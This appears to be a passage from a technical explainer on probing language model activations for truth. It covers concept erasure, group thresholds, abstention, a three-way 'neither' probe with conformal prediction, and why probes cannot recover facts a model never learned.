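Erasing a confound's direction from the activations can remove truth along with the confound, so erasure needs the same counterexamples as retraining. In the earlier two-feature example, ordinary truths sit at (1, 2) and ordinary falsehoods at (−1, −2), where the first number is truth and the second is common belief. A search for a "belief direction" using only these examples finds the line through both points. Erasing it moves both to (0, 0), and no probe can tell them apart. If the examples also include misconceptions and little-known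 truths in equal numbers, the belief direction is (0, 1), and erasing it leaves truth intact.

Separate thresholds for each group can correct scores that are all too high or too low, but they can't improve a poor ranking of true and false claims. When the AUROC is near 0.5, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. If the information lies along a different direction in another language, the rotation-and-shift correction may restore the ranking. Group thresholds also require someone to assign each claim to a group, which is hard for a claim in English about Bangladesh.

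Abstaining reduces errors by leaving uncertain claims unclassified, but it doesn't remove the gap between groups. If the probe in the example abstains on scores between −0.5 and 0.5, it wrongly rejects 7% of A's true claims and leaves 24% unclassified. For B, the figures are 24% and 38%. Researchers should correct the shift first and then choose the range in which the probe abstains.

### A probe with a third answer

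An ordinary probe classifies every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about the statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third class, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. They collected true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For "neither", they used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

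Their method works as follows:

1. Record the activations at every token of a statement, not just the last.
2. Train three linear classifiers, which separate true, false and "neither" statements from all the others. Each first finds the most informative tokens among the words that complete the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and then trains again using those tokens as its positive examples.
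3. Rescale the three scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and turn them into probabilities that add up to 1, using pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).
4. Use conformal prediction to decide whether the probabilities are clear enough for a verdict.

Conformal prediction uses labelled statements that the probe did not train on. In the 2025 version of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, each possible label y for a statement gets the score

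[1 − (p_y − the highest probability of any other label)] / 2,

which is near 0 if the probe strongly favours that label. The researchers find a cut-off q such that the correct label scores at most q for about 90% of these statements. For a new statement, they keep every label that scores at most q. If exactly one label remains, it becomes the verdict, and otherwise the probe abstains.

For example, let q be 0.4. If the probabilities of true, false and "neither" are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, the three labels score 0.25, 0.80 and 0.75, so the verdict is "true". If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the lowest score is 0.475, which is above q, so the probe abstains.

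The method guarantees that the remaining labels include the correct one for at least 90% of new statements, as long as these resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee applies to the average over all statements, so it may not hold within a group. If 90% of the statements come from group A and 10% from group B, the remaining labels could include the correct one for 95% of statements in A and only 45% in B, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. Choosing q separately for each group avoids this, but it requires labelled statements from each group.

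Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of statements about word meanings that each method classified correctly in the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, as reported in the 2025 version of their paper.

| Method | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| Difference-of-means probe with conformal prediction | 81% | 85% | 7% |
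| Three-way probe | 86% | 86% | 98% |

The difference-of-means probe could label a statement "neither" if its score was too unusual, but it classified 62% of the "neither" statements as false and 31% as true. Adding an abstention rule to an ordinary probe is therefore not enough to detect missing knowledge.

Most of the improvement probably comes from training on "neither" examples. A simpler three-class probe that used only the last token, without conformal prediction, did about as well as the full method on new statements of the kind it had trained on. The full method transferred better to other subjects but still lost accuracy. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on statements about cities averaged 0.96 on new ones and 0.62 on statements about medicines. Probes trained on word meanings transferred better, scoring 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines.

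The high accuracy on "neither" statements may depend on the invented names. The 2025 version reports that a name such as "Staakess" can produce a strong "neither" signal before the sentence is complete, and that early layers often detect this class well. The probe may therefore detect unfamiliar words rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. It could then label a true statement about a little-known village "neither", or miss a gap when all the names are famous. These errors would affect some groups more than others, because names from some countries are rarer in training text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that natural examples of unknown or ambiguous facts still need testing.

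They also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, because the "true" and "false" directions they found aren't exactly opposite. But adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, √3) for "neither". Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here, but the difference-of-means direction from the other two classes to the true one is (1.5, −0.87), and the one for false statements is (−1.5, −0.87). The cosine between these directions is −0.5, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

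### Facts the model never learned

A probe calculates its score from activations, which depend only on the text and the model's weights. If a model never learned who won a local election, its activations for "The mayor won re-election" are the same whether the mayor won or lost. Changing the probe's training data, its threshold or the direction erased from the activations can't make its score depend on the result. The probe may still do better than chance because mayors often win re-election, but it will be wrong about the mayors who lost.

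If the model learned a false claim as true, retraining the probe to classify it as false adds only the researcher's label. The correction will extend to other errors only if the activations show something they share with the labelled ones. Abstaining doesn't solve this either, because the model may represent a false claim as clearly as a true one.

An audit therefore needs outside evidence for events after the model's training text ends, local facts that the text rarely mentions, topics on which most available text repeats the same error, and facts that governments or political groups dispute. In these cases, agreement between the probe and the read-out is weak confirmation, because both depend on what the same model learned. An election record, a measurement or a witness can settle the question because it doesn't depend on the model's training.

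Someone can put such evidence in the prompt, and the probe's score may then show whether a claim fits it. But probes also tend to score false claims as true when a prompt presents them convincingly, so the result depends on how reliable the source is. A developer would have to retrain the model to correct the error permanently, and then repeat the audit, because further training can change the truth direction.
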